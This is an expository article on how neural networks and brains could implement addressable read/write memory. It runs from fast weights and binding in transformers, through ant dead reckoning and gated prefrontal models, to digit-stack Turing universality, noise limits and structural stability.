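Fast weights use a store that ordinary networks leave unused. A network with 1,000 units has only 1,000 activations but up to a million connections between them, and normally those connections change only in training. In 1987 Geoffrey Hinton and David Plaut proposed giving each connection a second weight that changes quickly and fades. To bind f to r, the network adds their outer product to a matrix A of fast weights:

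A ← λA + η f ⊗ r

The constant λ, slightly below 1, makes old bindings fade, and η sets how strongly the network writes a new one. Multiplying A by r recovers f. A is Smolensky's table stored in the connections instead of the activations. Smolensky noted that his binding units are formally identical to connection weights that store associations this way.

The extra storage can greatly reduce errors in small networks. In 2016 Jimmy Ba, Hinton and colleagues gave recurrent networks a short list of letters paired with digits, then asked for the digit that went with one of the letters. With 20 units, a network with fast weights made errors about 2% of the time and an LSTM about 60%. With 50 units, the LSTM had enough room in its ordinary state, and the advantage almost disappeared.

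Replacing a value is harder than adding one. If a program sets x to 7 and later to 9, the rule above leaves a mixture of the two. To overwrite cleanly, the network has to read the old value first and write only the difference:

A ← A + (f_new − A r) ⊗ r

If r has length 1, multiplying the new A by r gives exactly f_new, but the update also slightly changes any other binding whose role overlaps with r. With that correction, a matrix of fast weights can do most of what an addressable read/write memory does, but its size is fixed and its addresses interfere with one another.

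### Implementation and its critics

Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument already covered models like these. They argued that a network without structured representations can't explain systematicity, and that a network with them merely implements a classical machine. They had no objection to networks as a theory of implementation. But they thought such a theory would explain as little about how people think as molecular physics explains about why rivers bend, and that the psychology would remain classical.

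Smolensky wanted to avoid both options. He agreed that a network that carried out symbolic rules one at a time might be faster and tolerate more damage, but he thought it would be as brittle as any other rule-based program. In his view, symbols are a useful description of what the patterns represent, while the processing consists of many soft constraints acting on the whole pattern at once. In his tree representation, for example, a single linear operation can determine whether an item appears anywhere in a tree, without searching it branch by branch. Aydede's *Language of Thought* describes models of this kind as attempts to provide a combinatorial syntax, and processes sensitive to it, without a classical language of thought.

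Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, maintained that the solution still didn't work. Classicists often objected that a written sentence physically contains its words, whereas the pattern for John is nowhere in the summed table, so it can't cause anything. This seems too strict, because changing John to Bill changes the table, and with it everything the network computes from the table. The systematicity question is harder to settle. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists Pollack's and Smolensky's models among the proposed answers, but finds it generally unclear whether they met the challenge. A tensor product can represent "the girl loves John" as easily as "John loves the girl", but nothing forces a network to use tensor products.

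Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, took the opposite approach. They accepted that connectionism is a theory of implementation but argued that it is still relevant to psychology, because one can't specify how the mind works without considering what it runs on. One of their examples is speed. Neurons are slow, so a mental process that takes under a second has time for only about 100 steps in a row, or perhaps a few thousand. One way to add two numbers is to repeatedly subtract 1 from the first and add it to the second until the first reaches zero. This algorithm is correct, but it takes a million steps to add 1,000,000 and 1,000,000, and most people give the answer in less than a second.

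The example shows that hardware can rule out an algorithm, which is enough for Chater and Oaksford's conclusion. It also matters for memory, because a system that can take only a few steps needs to reach a stored item directly. A tape that the head must cross cell by cell is sufficient in theory, but too slow for such a system. Multiplying by a role retrieves its filler in one parallel step.

The dilemma matters much less for the question of what networks can compute. A network that implements a symbolic machine can do symbolic computation, whatever that implies about psychology. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted from the start that one could build a Turing machine out of a network. They thought nobody had shown how a network could have structured symbols without being a classical machine.

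### Binding in trained language models

In 1988 a modeller had to design the binding scheme by hand, but transformers can learn one. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a transformer on short programs in which each line set a variable to a number or to another variable. The network had to give the value of one variable, which could require following a chain of up to four assignments while ignoring irrelevant chains.

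In training, the network first guessed among the numbers, then relied on a shortcut that favoured assignments near the start of the program, and finally learned to follow the chains. To see how it followed them, the researchers altered its internal activations and watched how the answers changed. The network used the activations at each token's position as addressable memory, and particular attention heads, which carry out separate attention operations, moved information between positions. The network had no built-in binding operation. The shortcut phase also shows that the ability to bind was available to the network well before training led it to do so.

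Language models trained on ordinary text also bind things, though less cleanly. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested nine models on ten tasks, such as reading that Ann loves pie and then answering who loves pie. With short lists, the models mostly relied on position, retrieving whichever name belonged to, say, the second pair. As the lists grew, this method became noisy and unreliable for pairs in the middle. The models compensated both by using the word "pie" to look up the name and by using a more direct pointer to the name. A simple model that combined all three methods agreed with the language models' output probabilities about 95% of the time. The context window still contained every pair, so the longer lists made the right name harder to find but did not remove any information.

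## Whether brains need an addressable read/write memory

Randy Gallistel and Adam King argue in *Memory and the computational brain* (2009) that brains must contain something like a computer's memory. Much of their evidence comes from insects, so it doesn't depend on whether people reason like computers.

The argument for an addressable read/write memory starts from the fact that computation combines information that arrives at different times, so a brain has to carry earlier information forward in a form it can still compute with. Gallistel (2017), in *Learning and Representation*, distinguishes signals, such as nerve impulses, which carry information from place to place, from symbols, which carry it from one time to a later one. In a computer, the symbols are bit patterns in memory registers. Nagle, Stevensen and Ball (2021) explain in *Is addressable memory required for spatial cognition*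 that Gallistel and King call a memory read/write if storage is separate from processing and the information comes back unaltered. It is addressable if the system can find an item by its location or content.

### The ant's running sum

A desert ant wanders until it finds food and then heads straight back to its nest, even without landmarks. It does this by dead reckoning, adding each movement to the sum of all the earlier ones. If it has walked 30 paces east and 40 north, the sum is (30, 40), and the nest is 50 paces away in the opposite direction. The memory that holds the sum must not lose any of it over time because, as Gallistel points out, the brain would then represent an ant that was standing still as getting closer to home.

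Gallistel (2021) estimates in *The physical basis of memory* that an ant with 1 mm paces updates its position about a million times on a kilometre-long trip. A 21-bit number has about two million possible values, which covers a million paces in either direction, so storing both coordinates of the ant's position takes 42 bits.

A machine that can add needs only two registers and a rule for adding to track an ant's position. Simpler designs need far more. A look-up table would need an entry for every possible route, and with only 36 directions to choose from, there are 36¹⁰, or almost 4 × 10¹⁵, routes of just ten paces. A finite-state machine is more compact because routes that end in the same place can share a state. But there are still about 4 × 10¹² pairs of coordinates, and an ant could neither inherit nor learn a rule table that listed each one separately.

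The rule table would be too long, because 42 on/off cells have 2⁴² combined states. As with the LSTM that tracked nested brackets, this is evidence for a memory that a general rule can read and update, but not for one that has to grow, since 42 bits would be enough for a trip of that length.

Gallistel and King also claim that networks of neurons, as neuroscientists usually describe them, don't supply such a memory. On the usual account, learning changes the strength of synapses, the connections between neurons. *The Demise of the Synapse As the Locus of Memory* (Trettenbrein, 2016) summarises one of their objections. The strength of an association depends on several features of the experience, so nobody can work backwards from the strength to any one of them. A few pairings of two events close together might leave the same strength as many pairings further apart. In the Brain Inspired podcast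 episode *BI 126 Randy Gallistel*, Gallistel says that conversations with neuroscientists usually end when he asks how synapses store a number, such as how the pattern for 11 would differ from the pattern for 3.

### A network with two billion connections

Gallistel and King's main example of the inefficiency of doing without an addressable read/write memory is a network that Alexei Samsonovich and Bruce McNaughton published in 1997. Mole (2014), in *Dead Reckoning in the Desert Ant*, reviews each of Gallistel and King's objections to it. One of the network's arrays has 45,000 neurons that represent places. Each neuron excites its neighbours and inhibits all the others, so activity gathers in a single cluster, whose position marks the animal's location. Connecting every neuron to every other takes 45,000², or about two billion, connections, and the network has seven large arrays. An ant has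 only a few hundred thousand neurons. The comparison with an ant is a little unfair, since Samsonovich and McNaughton were modelling rats, but two billion connections is a lot for a position that takes a few dozen bits to store.

The model also treated the ground as the surface of a doughnut so that the map would have no edges. Its designers capped the activity in each array instead of simulating the inhibition that would have to limit it.

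Gallistel and King's most important objection was that a stored number would leak away or grow. They thought the only widely proposed way for neurons to store a number was to pass it around a loop. If each pass multiplies the number by 0.99 and the loop runs ten times a second, only 37% of the number is left after ten seconds. If each pass multiplies it by 1.01, the number grows 2.7-fold. Real neurons can't keep the multiplier at exactly 1. Even a multiplier of 0.9999 would lose about 45% of the number in ten minutes, and ants forage for longer than that.

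### Counting with cells that stay on

Mole's reply relies on a smaller network that Ulysses Bernardet and colleagues published in 2008. It has no map and stores only how far the ant has gone in each of 36 compass directions, 10° apart:

1. One of 36 heading cells fires to indicate the current direction, and a single speed cell fires faster when the ant walks faster.
2. In another group of 36 cells, the cell for the current direction fires at a rate proportional to the speed.
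3. Each cell in that group connects to its own column of 100 memory cells. Whenever it fires, each memory cell in the column has a 5% chance of switching on, and it then stays on.
4. For the journey home, 36 summing cells add up the active cells in each column.
5. A final group of 36 cells, one for each direction, compares the totals. Each receives strong excitation from the total for its own direction, weaker excitation from nearby directions and inhibition from the opposite side. The most active cell gives the overall direction of the journey, and the nest lies the other way.

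The last step approximates vector addition. With ideal weights, the cell for direction φ would compute Σ n_k cos(φ − θ_k), where n_k is the number of active cells in the column for direction θ_k. If 30 cells are active in the column for east and 40 in the column for north, the winning cell is the one for 50° north of east, while the exact answer is 53°. Bernardet and colleagues used a bell-shaped curve instead of the cosine because they considered it more realistic for neurons.

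Tested on the recorded walks of 17 ants, the network found the direction of the starting point with an error of around 20°, comparable to that of real ants. Mole gives its size as 5,151 neurons and 5,187 synapses. The number of synapses looks too low, since 3,600 memory cells with one input and one output each make 7,200 connections, but both figures are far smaller than two billion.

In this network, a column stores 11 by having 11 cells on, which answers Gallistel's question about 11 and 3. Gallistel calls such tally-like codes grossly inefficient, and seven bits could indeed store the same counts as 100 cells. The columns also fill up, with about half the cells on after 14 firings and about 92 on after 50, so the count soon falls behind the distance. For a kilometre-long trip, the network would need bigger columns or a much lower chance of each cell switching on. Each cell would then stand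 for many paces, but that may not matter, because an animal whose heading is off by 20° doesn't seem to need a count of every millimetre.

Neurons also can't keep firing for long enough. The review that Bernardet and colleagues cited describes persistent firing that lasts from hundreds of milliseconds to tens of seconds, but an ant may walk for tens of minutes. Mole therefore adds loops, and the memory cells pass their pattern to these loops before it fades. The loops don't leak in the same way, because each cell is either on or off. Suppose a cell fires at strength 1 whenever its input is above 0.5. If the loop weakens the signal to 0.8, the cell still fires at strength 1, so nothing is lost however often the signal goes round. Mole argues for this without simulating it, but digital computers keep their data intact in the same way.

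Neuroscientists have also found a circuit in insects that holds a quantity steady, a ring of neurons in which a bump of activity tracks the direction the animal is facing. *Emergent spatial goals in an integrative model of the insect central complex* builds on this circuit. Dead reckoning also requires the distance walked, which an insect can't check the way it can check its heading against the sun.

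Mole accepts that dead reckoning needs some kind of read/write memory. He also accepts that Gallistel is probably right about more sophisticated kinds of cognition, which may depend on a mechanism nobody has discovered. He denies only that the ant's journey home is evidence of such a mechanism. But the Bernardet network is an incomplete model even of the ant. According to Gallistel, an ant that finds food copies its current position into another place in memory so that it can return later. The network's columns only count upwards, and it has nowhere to store a copy.

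### Numbers inside the cell

Gallistel and King suspect that the basic unit of memory is a molecule, perhaps RNA. RNA is a chain of four kinds of nucleotide, so each nucleotide can hold two bits, and eleven are enough for a 21-bit number. Adding a nucleotide uses one molecule of ATP, which supplies the cell's energy, while sending a single nerve impulse uses about 100 million. Even if an ant built two new eleven-nucleotide strands at every pace, a million paces would use about 22 million ATP molecules, less than a quarter of what one impulse uses.

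Speed is a bigger problem for the proposal. A million paces in an hour is about 280 a second, which leaves less than 4 milliseconds for each. By Gallistel's figures, building a 21-bit strand takes about a fifth of a second. An ant would have to add up dozens of paces in some faster form, presumably electrical activity, before writing each new total. The molecules could store the total for a long time, but they couldn't be the whole working memory.

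Trettenbrein collects experimental evidence for storage inside cells. In neurons from a sea slug, long-term memory persisted after researchers used drugs to remove the synapses that had grown during learning. In the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement, single neurons called Purkinje cells learned the time between two stimuli, and the timing mechanism seemed to be inside the cell. In another study, animals lost a memory after researchers blocked the production of new proteins, but it returned when the researchers used light to activate the neurons involved in learning it. Synapses also come and go so quickly that some memories outlast them.

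The Purkinje cell findings are the most relevant, because a time interval is the kind of quantity Gallistel has in mind. The results on light and on turnover are equally consistent with memories stored in the pattern of connections across many synapses. None of the experiments shows a cell storing a number that other cells can later read. Researchers investigated molecular theories of memory in the mid-twentieth century and abandoned them for lack of evidence.

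Gallistel compares the situation to a nineteenth-century dispute about the age of the sun. The physicist Lord Kelvin held that the sun could not be more than 100 million years old because no known process could have heated it for longer, and then physicists discovered radioactivity. The comparison is a good reason not to reject the argument just because nobody has found the molecule. But it supports the argument only if the known mechanisms cannot provide a read/write memory, and that claim is the weakest part of the case. Gallistel and King acknowledge that circulating activity or synaptic strengths could form such a memory, so their objection is that these would be inefficient or unreliable.

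Western scrub jays are a useful test case because they hide and retrieve thousands of caches of food. If they learn after hiding a food that it perishes, they avoid it. Nagle and colleagues compared the jays with a correlation matrix memory, a network that stores pairs of patterns in one table of connection strengths, much like Smolensky's tables of bindings. By the crosstalk formula for such tables, a network with 100,000-entry addresses could recall 1,000 caches with errors about a tenth the size of the right answer. If each cache took 100 numbers to describe, the table would need ten million connections, which isn't many for a bird's brain. So synapses could plausibly store the caches, though this doesn't show that jays use them this way.

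### A few slots with gates

Some neuroscientists have built small read/write memories out of model neurons. In one family of models, the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, keeps items in mind through sustained firing, and the basal ganglia, a group of structures deeper in the brain, control when the items change. *Indirection and symbol-like processing in the prefrontal cortex and basal ganglia* (Kriete, Noelle and colleagues, 2013) describes how the basal ganglia send separate signals to different stripes, which are small patches of densely connected neurons in the prefrontal cortex. A signal can make a stripe take in a new item, keep the one it has or pass it on to other parts of the brain, so each stripe is a memory slot with gates for writing and reading.

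The 1-2-AX task shows why the slots need separate gates. A person sees a series of digits and letters and responds to each with L or R. After a 1, the target is A followed by X. After a 2, it is B followed by Y. The right response is R at the end of a target and L everywhere else, and 3, C and Z are distractions. Two slots are enough:

| Input | Digit slot afterwards | Letter slot afterwards | Response |
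|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | empty | L |
| A | 1 | A | L |
| C | 1 | A | L |
| X | 1 | empty | R |
| B | 1 | B | L |
| 2 | 2 | empty | L |
| B | 2 | B | L |
| Y | 2 | empty | R |

The gate for the letter slot opens several times while the gate for the digit slot stays shut. If one gate controlled the whole memory, storing the A would wipe out the 1. The task needs very little storage, since a finite-state machine can do it with five states (nothing yet, 1, 2, 1 then A, and 2 then B). It is difficult because the network must change one item while keeping another, and must learn which inputs to ignore.

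Kriete and colleagues then used the same circuit for variable binding. When their network reads "Bob ate steak", it might put "ate" in stripe 2 and store the address "stripe 2" in a separate stripe reserved for the verb. To recall the verb, the network opens the gate of the verb stripe. The address there opens the gate of stripe 2, which supplies "ate". Computer scientists call this way of using a pointer "indirection".

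Four networks were each trained on 200 of the 1,000 possible sentences with three roles and a vocabulary of ten words. An ordinary recurrent network without gates did poorly on every kind of new sentence. A network with gates only for storing words could handle new combinations, but it failed if a sentence contained two words that had never appeared together in training. Adding gates for reading solved that problem, because only one word at a time influenced the answer. Only the network with pointers could also handle words in roles they had never filled, since it processes an address the same way whatever word is stored there.

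This network has an addressable read/write memory made of fairly realistic parts, and it learned when to open the gates. But the memory is small and fixed, with 15 stripes for words and nine for addresses. The network can point only to stripes it has used before, and its pointers can't be nested to arbitrary depth. The researchers also labelled each word with its role and designed the address code by hand.

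### The human Turing machine

*The human Turing machine* (Zylberberg, Dehaene and colleagues, 2011) proposes how a brain could carry out many steps in a row. Each possible step is a rule of the form "if memory contains this, do that", and a group of neurons represents each rule. The groups compete, and each becomes more active as the senses and memory provide evidence for its rule. The first group to reach a threshold wins and changes the contents of working memory, which plays the part of a Turing machine's tape. The new contents then influence the next competition.

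Each step takes about 100 to 250 milliseconds, so such a brain would perform four to ten steps a second. The threshold also turns a noisy, graded signal into an all-or-nothing result, which keeps small errors from building up over many steps. The researchers cite experiments as evidence that some mental operations happen one at a time. When people in these experiments attempt two quick tasks at once, the second is delayed until they have dealt with the first.

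Zylberberg and colleagues call the result approximately equivalent to a Turing machine. That is too strong, because sustained firing in a fixed number of neurons can't grow like a tape, though they list the brain's equivalent of the tape as an open question, along with how neurons represent variables. *A neuronal device for the control of multi-step computations* (Zylberberg, Paz and colleagues, 2013) addresses the question about variables with a network that uses pointers to assign a value to a variable, retrieve it and check whether two variables are equal.

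*Reasoning with programs in replay*, a newer paper, studies how people run programs in their heads. Participants learned operations that changed a cartoon face, such as swapping its hat, then had to work through new sequences of operations without seeing the steps. The face had only three features with two options each, so they had to track three bits and their place in the program.

### What people can keep in mind

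People can hold only a few items in working memory at once. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller put the limit at about seven items, such as digits or words. In a 2001 review, Nelson Cowan lowered the estimate to about four for tasks in which people can't silently repeat the items or group them together.

Grouping items lets people remember much longer sequences. In the late 1970s, a student who could at first repeat about seven digits learned to repeat 79 after more than 230 hours of practice, largely by treating groups of digits as running times, which were already familiar to him. In *Symbols and mental programs*, Dehaene, Al Roumi and colleagues suggest that people compress patterns in mathematics, music and shapes into short mental programs. For example, "repeat AB six times" is easier to hold in mind than twelve separate letters.

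Long-term memory holds far more than working memory. *Key-value memory in the brain* (2025), a review of how brains and machines store and retrieve information, argues that how well people remember is limited mainly by retrieval rather than capacity. It describes a memory that uses one representation to store an item and another to find it, like the values and keys in a transformer's attention.

Working on paper helps with both capacity and retrieval. To multiply 347 by 286 mentally, one has to work out 2,082, 27,760 and 69,400, and remember the first two while calculating the third. That means holding nine digits in memory, plus any carries. On paper, one needs to remember only the current carry and the next pair of digits to multiply. The layout also makes each digit easy to find again, because its column shows its place value.

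## Memory stored in the digits of a neuron's activity

A neural network can in theory store more information in a single activation by giving it more digits. In the early 1990s, Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag used this idea to prove that a recurrent network with a fixed number of units and fixed weights can simulate any Turing machine. The network's memory grows because its activations gain digits.

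Cabessa and Villa (2014), in *An Attractor-Based Complexity Measurement for Boolean Recurrent Neural Networks*, call this a standard result in the field, and it is often what people mean when they say recurrent networks are Turing-complete. Earlier work had shown that networks with on-off units are equivalent to finite-state machines. Siegelmann and Sontag obtained the power of a Turing machine by letting a unit take any value between 0 and 1.

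### A stack inside one number

Their units apply the function sat(x), which gives 0 if x is below 0, 1 if x is above 1, and x itself in between. One unit can hold a whole stack of bits. If the bits are a₁, a₂ and so on, with a₁ on top, the unit's activation is

q = Σ (2a_i + 1)/4^i

In base 4, q has one digit after the point for each bit, 1 for a 0 and 3 for a 1. An empty stack is q = 0. Cabessa (2019), in *Turing complete neural computation based on synaptic plasticity*, uses the same code and gives the formulas for working with it:

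- The top bit is sat(4q − 2).
- Removing the top bit gives 4q − 2 × top − 1.
- Adding a bit a gives q/4 + (2a + 1)/4.

Multiplying by 4 moves every base-4 digit one place to the left, and dividing by 4 moves them one place to the right. In Cabessa's example, the stack 0110 has the code q = 1/4 + 3/16 + 3/64 + 1/256 = 125/256. Here 4q − 2 is slightly below zero, so the top bit is 0. Removing it gives 125/64 − 1 = 61/64, the code for 110. Now 4q − 2 is about 1.8, so the top bit is 1, and removing it gives 61/16 − 3 = 13/16, the code for 10.

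The code skips the digits 0 and 2 to leave a gap between values of q with different top bits. If the top bit is 0, q is at least 1/4 and less than 1/2, and if the top bit is 1, q is at least 3/4. In ordinary binary, 0.0111111 and 0.1000000 start with different digits but differ by only 1/128, and longer strings can be closer still. The output of a sat unit changes gradually with its input, so it can only give exactly 0 or 1 if the two cases stay well apart.

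The network also has to choose between adding a bit, removing one and leaving the stack alone. It computes all three results at every step. For each result v, it computes sat(v + c − 1), where c is 1 if the controller chose that operation and 0 if not. Since v lies between 0 and 1, this gives v for the chosen operation and 0 for the others, so adding the three gives the new value of the stack. The controller's rules need the same kind of unit. If s is 1 when the machine is in a particular state, and t is 1 when the top bit of its stack is 1, then sat(s + t − 1) is 1 only when both conditions hold.

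Two such stacks replace the tape, one for each side of the head. Each has the symbol nearest the head on top, and the symbol under the head belongs to the right stack. An empty stack represents the blank cells beyond the end of the tape. This is how the machine that adds 1 to 1011 finishes its work, starting at step 5, when it has reached the last digit and begun to carry:

| Step | State | Left stack | Its code | Right stack | Its code |
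|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | carry | 101 | 55/64 | 1 | 3/4 |
| 6 | carry | 01 | 7/16 | 10 | 13/16 |
| 7 | carry | 1 | 3/4 | 000 | 21/64 |
| 8 | halted | empty | 0 | 1100 | 245/256 |

At step 5 the symbol under the head is 1, so the machine has to write 0 and move left. The network removes the 1 from the right stack (3/4 becomes 0) and puts a 0 in its place (0 becomes 1/4). It then moves the top bit of the left stack, a 1, to the right stack, which changes the left value from 55/64 to 7/16 and the right value from 1/4 to 13/16. The final right stack, 1100, is the answer.

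Siegelmann and Sontag found a network of 886 units that can simulate a universal Turing machine in this way. The network must first load its input into a stack. In Cabessa's version, it adds each input bit to a stack as the bit arrives. This leaves the last bit on top, so the network then moves all the bits to a second stack to restore their order.

The proof requires the weights to be fractions. Siegelmann and Sontag also showed that networks with arbitrary real weights are more powerful than Turing machines. The extra power comes from the infinitely many digits of a weight, which can store answers in advance, but nobody could build such a network.

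### Twelve symbols in a 24-bit number

Each symbol in the stack takes one base-4 digit, or two bits. The usual 32-bit number format keeps 24 significant bits, so a unit can hold exactly 12 symbols. Many neural networks run in 16-bit formats, which keep 11 or 8 significant bits, enough for five or four symbols. The 64-bit format has room for 26. Akhlaghpour puts the realistic limit of the method at less than a few dozen bits.

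If the network adds a thirteenth symbol in the 32-bit format, rounding damages the bottom one. If the bottom symbol is 0, rounding deletes it. If it is 1, the number rounds up to the code for the other twelve symbols followed by an endless run of 1s. Once the network has removed those twelve, q is exactly 1, and removing the top symbol gives 4 − 2 − 1 = 1 again. The stack never becomes empty, so a machine searching for the end of its tape will never find it.

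A programmer could get round this with software that gives each number as many digits as it needs. The network would then be universal for as long as the computer had memory to spare. But the growing memory would be the computer's, and the network would use it very inefficiently. With a million symbols on the tape, the network would multiply and divide two-million-bit numbers at every step, whereas a Turing machine changes a single cell. Some proofs that transformers are universal also assume activations with unlimited digits.

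With a fixed number of bits for each activation, a recurrent network is only a finite-state machine, whatever its weights are.

### Counting in gated networks

Some finite-state machines are much more useful than others, and some recurrent networks make better use of their bits than a digit stack does. The LSTM has memory cells that follow the rule

c_t = f_t c_{t−1} + i_t g_t

Here f and i are gates between 0 and 1, and g is a new value between −1 and 1. If both gates are at 1, and g is 1 for one kind of symbol and −1 for another, the cell counts up for the first and down for the second. The related gated recurrent unit (GRU) instead uses h_t = z_t h_{t−1} + (1 − z_t) g_t. This is a weighted average of the old and new values, so it always stays between −1 and 1. To count, a GRU would have to store its count in ever finer digits of h.

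In 2018 Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav tested whether this difference matters in practice. They trained LSTMs and GRUs with ten units each to recognise strings of n a's followed by n b's, for n up to 100. The LSTM still worked well beyond that length, while the GRU made mistakes on strings shorter than some it had trained on. The activations of some LSTM cells rose steadily through the a's and fell through the b's, and the GRU had no cells like these. They found the same difference with strings of n a's, n b's and n c's, a pattern that no pushdown machine can recognise.

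In the 32-bit format, a cell's 24 bits of precision can hold a stack of 12 symbols or a count of up to 16,777,216, after which adding 1 has no effect. The LSTM is still formally a finite-state machine, but no string of ordinary length will reach its counting limit.

Two counters are enough for universal computation, but that doesn't make the LSTM even approximately universal. One problem is time, because an LSTM normally reads a new input symbol at every step, and Cabessa points out that machines with any number of counters are not universal under that restriction. The other problem is the limited size of the counters. If one counter stores everything as 2ˣ3ʸ5ᶻ and has a limit of 16 million, x can't exceed 24, so the stack stored in x can hold about four binary digits.

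### Errors that grow as the stack empties

So far the only errors have come from rounding. In a brain or an analog chip, random disturbances also change the activations.

Any small error added to q grows by a factor of 4 each time the network removes a symbol, because removal multiplies q by 4. The codes for 0 on top and 1 on top are 1/4 apart, so an error of more than 1/8 can make even an ideal reader confuse them. An error of one millionth grows to 0.066 after eight removals and 0.26 after nine, so the network can safely read the first nine symbols but not the tenth. Storing q with more digits wouldn't help, because the disturbance would change those digits too. Adding symbols shrinks an existing error by a factor of 4 each time, but the network has to remove those symbols to reach the ones beneath them, and the error then returns to its old size.

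Noise of a given strength therefore sets a maximum depth for the stack. *A Survey on Continuous Time Computations* (Bournez and Campagnolo, 2009) describes a general theorem of this kind by Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen. It applies to a large class of machines that work step by step with continuous values in a bounded range, with random noise of limited size at every step. If such a machine must answer correctly with a probability that stays clearly above one half on inputs of every length, it can recognise only what a finite-state machine can. The noise blurs neighbouring states together, so only finitely many states in a bounded range remain distinguishable.

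Networks with Gaussian noise can compute even less. Maass and Sontag showed that they can recognise only patterns that depend on a fixed number of the most recent symbols. They can't solve the parity problem, because Gaussian noise has no maximum size and so each step has some chance of switching "odd" to "even". If that chance were one in a thousand, the answer after 3,000 digits would be right 50.1% of the time. This second theorem matters less in practice than the limit on the depth of a digit stack, which applies at ordinary lengths. Errors that switch the parity are so rare in digital hardware that a parity network can run for as long as anyone wants.

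Writing the tape as a large whole number can make it resistant to noise. Daniel Graça, Manuel Campagnolo and Jorge Buescu proved that systems of polynomial differential equations can simulate Turing machines despite small errors, if their variables can grow without limit. Neighbouring whole numbers are always 1 apart, so the system can correct any error of up to a quarter. But a stretch of tape with 100 decimal digits would need a variable as large as 10¹⁰⁰, and no voltage or chemical concentration can reach that value.

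### Structural stability and Moore's conjecture

Noise changes a system's state, but the system's rule can also be slightly wrong. For instance, a physical connection might have a strength of 4.01 where the design calls for 4. If the removal step had this error, a network reading a 1 with a long run of 0s beneath it would get 1, 0, 0, 0 and then, wrongly, another 1.

Mathematicians call a system structurally stable if every system with a sufficiently similar rule behaves in the same way, apart from a continuous change of coordinates. The loop that Gallistel and King criticised, which stores a number by multiplying it by exactly 1 on each pass, is not structurally stable. The on/off loops in Mole's reply, however, still have two resting values, on and off, after a small change to their weights or thresholds.

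A chaotic system is unpredictable because tiny differences in its starting point grow, but its overall pattern of behaviour may survive a small change in the rule.

Cristopher Moore, who first showed that a system with a few continuous variables can simulate a Turing machine, thought structural stability was a reasonable test of whether such a system could exist in nature. He conjectured that no finite-dimensional system can be universal if it is structurally stable, or if it is "generic" (roughly, typical) by any other reasonable definition. A finite-dimensional system is one described by a fixed number of variables, such as a network with a fixed number of units. Akhlaghpour found that no published example of a universal finite-dimensional system was structurally stable.

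In *Computational Dynamical Systems*, Cotler and Rezchikov (2024) proved the part about structural stability for a precise definition of universality. Their definition requires an encoder, which turns each configuration of the Turing machine into a point in the system's space, and a decoder, which turns points back into configurations. Both must be easy to compute, because a powerful decoder could do all the computation itself. The simulation is robust if a region around each encoded point decodes to the same configuration, so that a slightly wrong starting point still leads to the right result. The regions can get smaller as the tape gets longer.

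Without that last allowance, every region would have to be at least a certain size, so a bounded space would have room for only finitely many and the system would be a finite-state machine. Cotler and Rezchikov constructed a smooth map of a disk that is robustly universal in their sense, with regions that shrink by a factor of three for each extra binary digit.

They then showed that a structurally stable system can't do this:

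1. A universal machine can run any number of different programs that loop forever. Choose N of them.
2. In a robust simulation, each loop has its own region, and the system keeps returning that region to itself. The N regions don't overlap.
3. The long-run behaviour of a structurally stable system divides into a finite number of pieces, such as resting points, cycles and chaotic sets. The rule of the system fixes that number.
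4. Each of the N regions must contain at least one whole piece, so N can't be larger than the number of pieces. But N can be as large as one likes, which is a contradiction.

The argument resembles the one about brackets, but it uses pieces of long-run behaviour instead of states. Cotler and Rezchikov describe each piece as a memory bank that can hold only a bounded amount of data.

The theorem covers smooth, reversible systems that receive no input after they start. It doesn't directly cover Siegelmann and Sontag's network, whose sat function has corners and discards information, or any network that receives new input at each step. Cotler and Rezchikov leave input-driven systems to separate work.

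Cotler and Rezchikov leave the part of Moore's claim about generic systems as a conjecture. They could prove it only with extra assumptions, mainly that the regions shrink in an orderly way as the tape grows and that each simulated step takes the same amount of time. The matter would have been settled if nearly all smooth systems were structurally stable, as mathematicians once hoped, but that turned out to be false.

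In 1998, Moore made a separate conjecture, since disproved, that no analytic map on a compact space, such as a sphere, could simulate a universal Turing machine with a reasonable encoding. Analytic maps are smooth enough for a power series to describe them near every point. *Turing Universality of the Incompressible Euler Equations and a Conjecture of Moore* (Cardona, Miranda and Peralta-Salas, 2021) constructs a counterexample on a 17-dimensional sphere. The construction starts with polynomial equations that store the tape as whole numbers, then wraps the infinite space of those equations around the sphere. Larger numbers end up closer to one of the poles, so long tapes are as hard to tell apart as the last digits of an activation. The counterexample is not evidence that a structurally stable system could be universal.

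### Turning a knob at random

*The Computational Capacity of the Logistic Family* (Rojas and Yampolsky, 2026) shows how rare universality can be in a simple system, the map f(x) = ax(1 − x), where a is a fixed number between 0 and 4. Applying the map repeatedly from x = 0.5 gives a sequence of values, each of which becomes a 1 if it is at least 0.5 and a 0 otherwise. For a = 3.5, the values cycle through about 0.875, 0.383, 0.827 and 0.501, so the digits repeat 1011.

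To use the map as a computer, Rojas and Yampolsky give every whole number n a code word and count n as accepted if its code word appears anywhere in the sequence. Some values of a make this system Turing-complete, in the sense that deciding which numbers it accepts is as hard as deciding which programs halt. But for almost every a, an ordinary algorithm that can look up the digits of a can decide whether any given n is accepted in polynomial time. The probability that a randomly chosen a makes the system Turing-complete is zero.

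They also proved that every universal value of a makes the map chaotic. A large share of the other values are chaotic too. To find a universal value, they take the infinite sequence that a suitable program would print and narrow down a, digit by digit, so that the map produces that sequence. The digits of a therefore play the same role as the digits of an activation in Siegelmann and Sontag's network. Almost any error in the digits of a gives a map that isn't universal.

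The logistic map has only one variable and one setting, so a network with thousands of units might behave differently. The result nevertheless supports Moore's view that universality in such systems depends on exact tuning. Neural networks on digital computers can meet this requirement because the computer repeats the same arithmetic every time, but they are limited by its precision. A brain would have difficulty with both exact tuning and precision.

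### Counters in the synapses

Researchers have tried to keep the network's universality without activations that have many digits. Cabessa moved the memory from the units to the connections. The network stores a count of n as a connection strength of 1 − 1/2ⁿ, which gives 0, 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on. Adding one to the count halves the distance between the strength and 1, and subtracting one doubles it. The network makes these changes with a learning rule that neuroscientists have observed in real synapses. The rule strengthens a connection if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one and weakens it if the order is reversed. Another connection stores the controller's state as one of a fixed list of strengths. With this controller and two counters, the network is universal.

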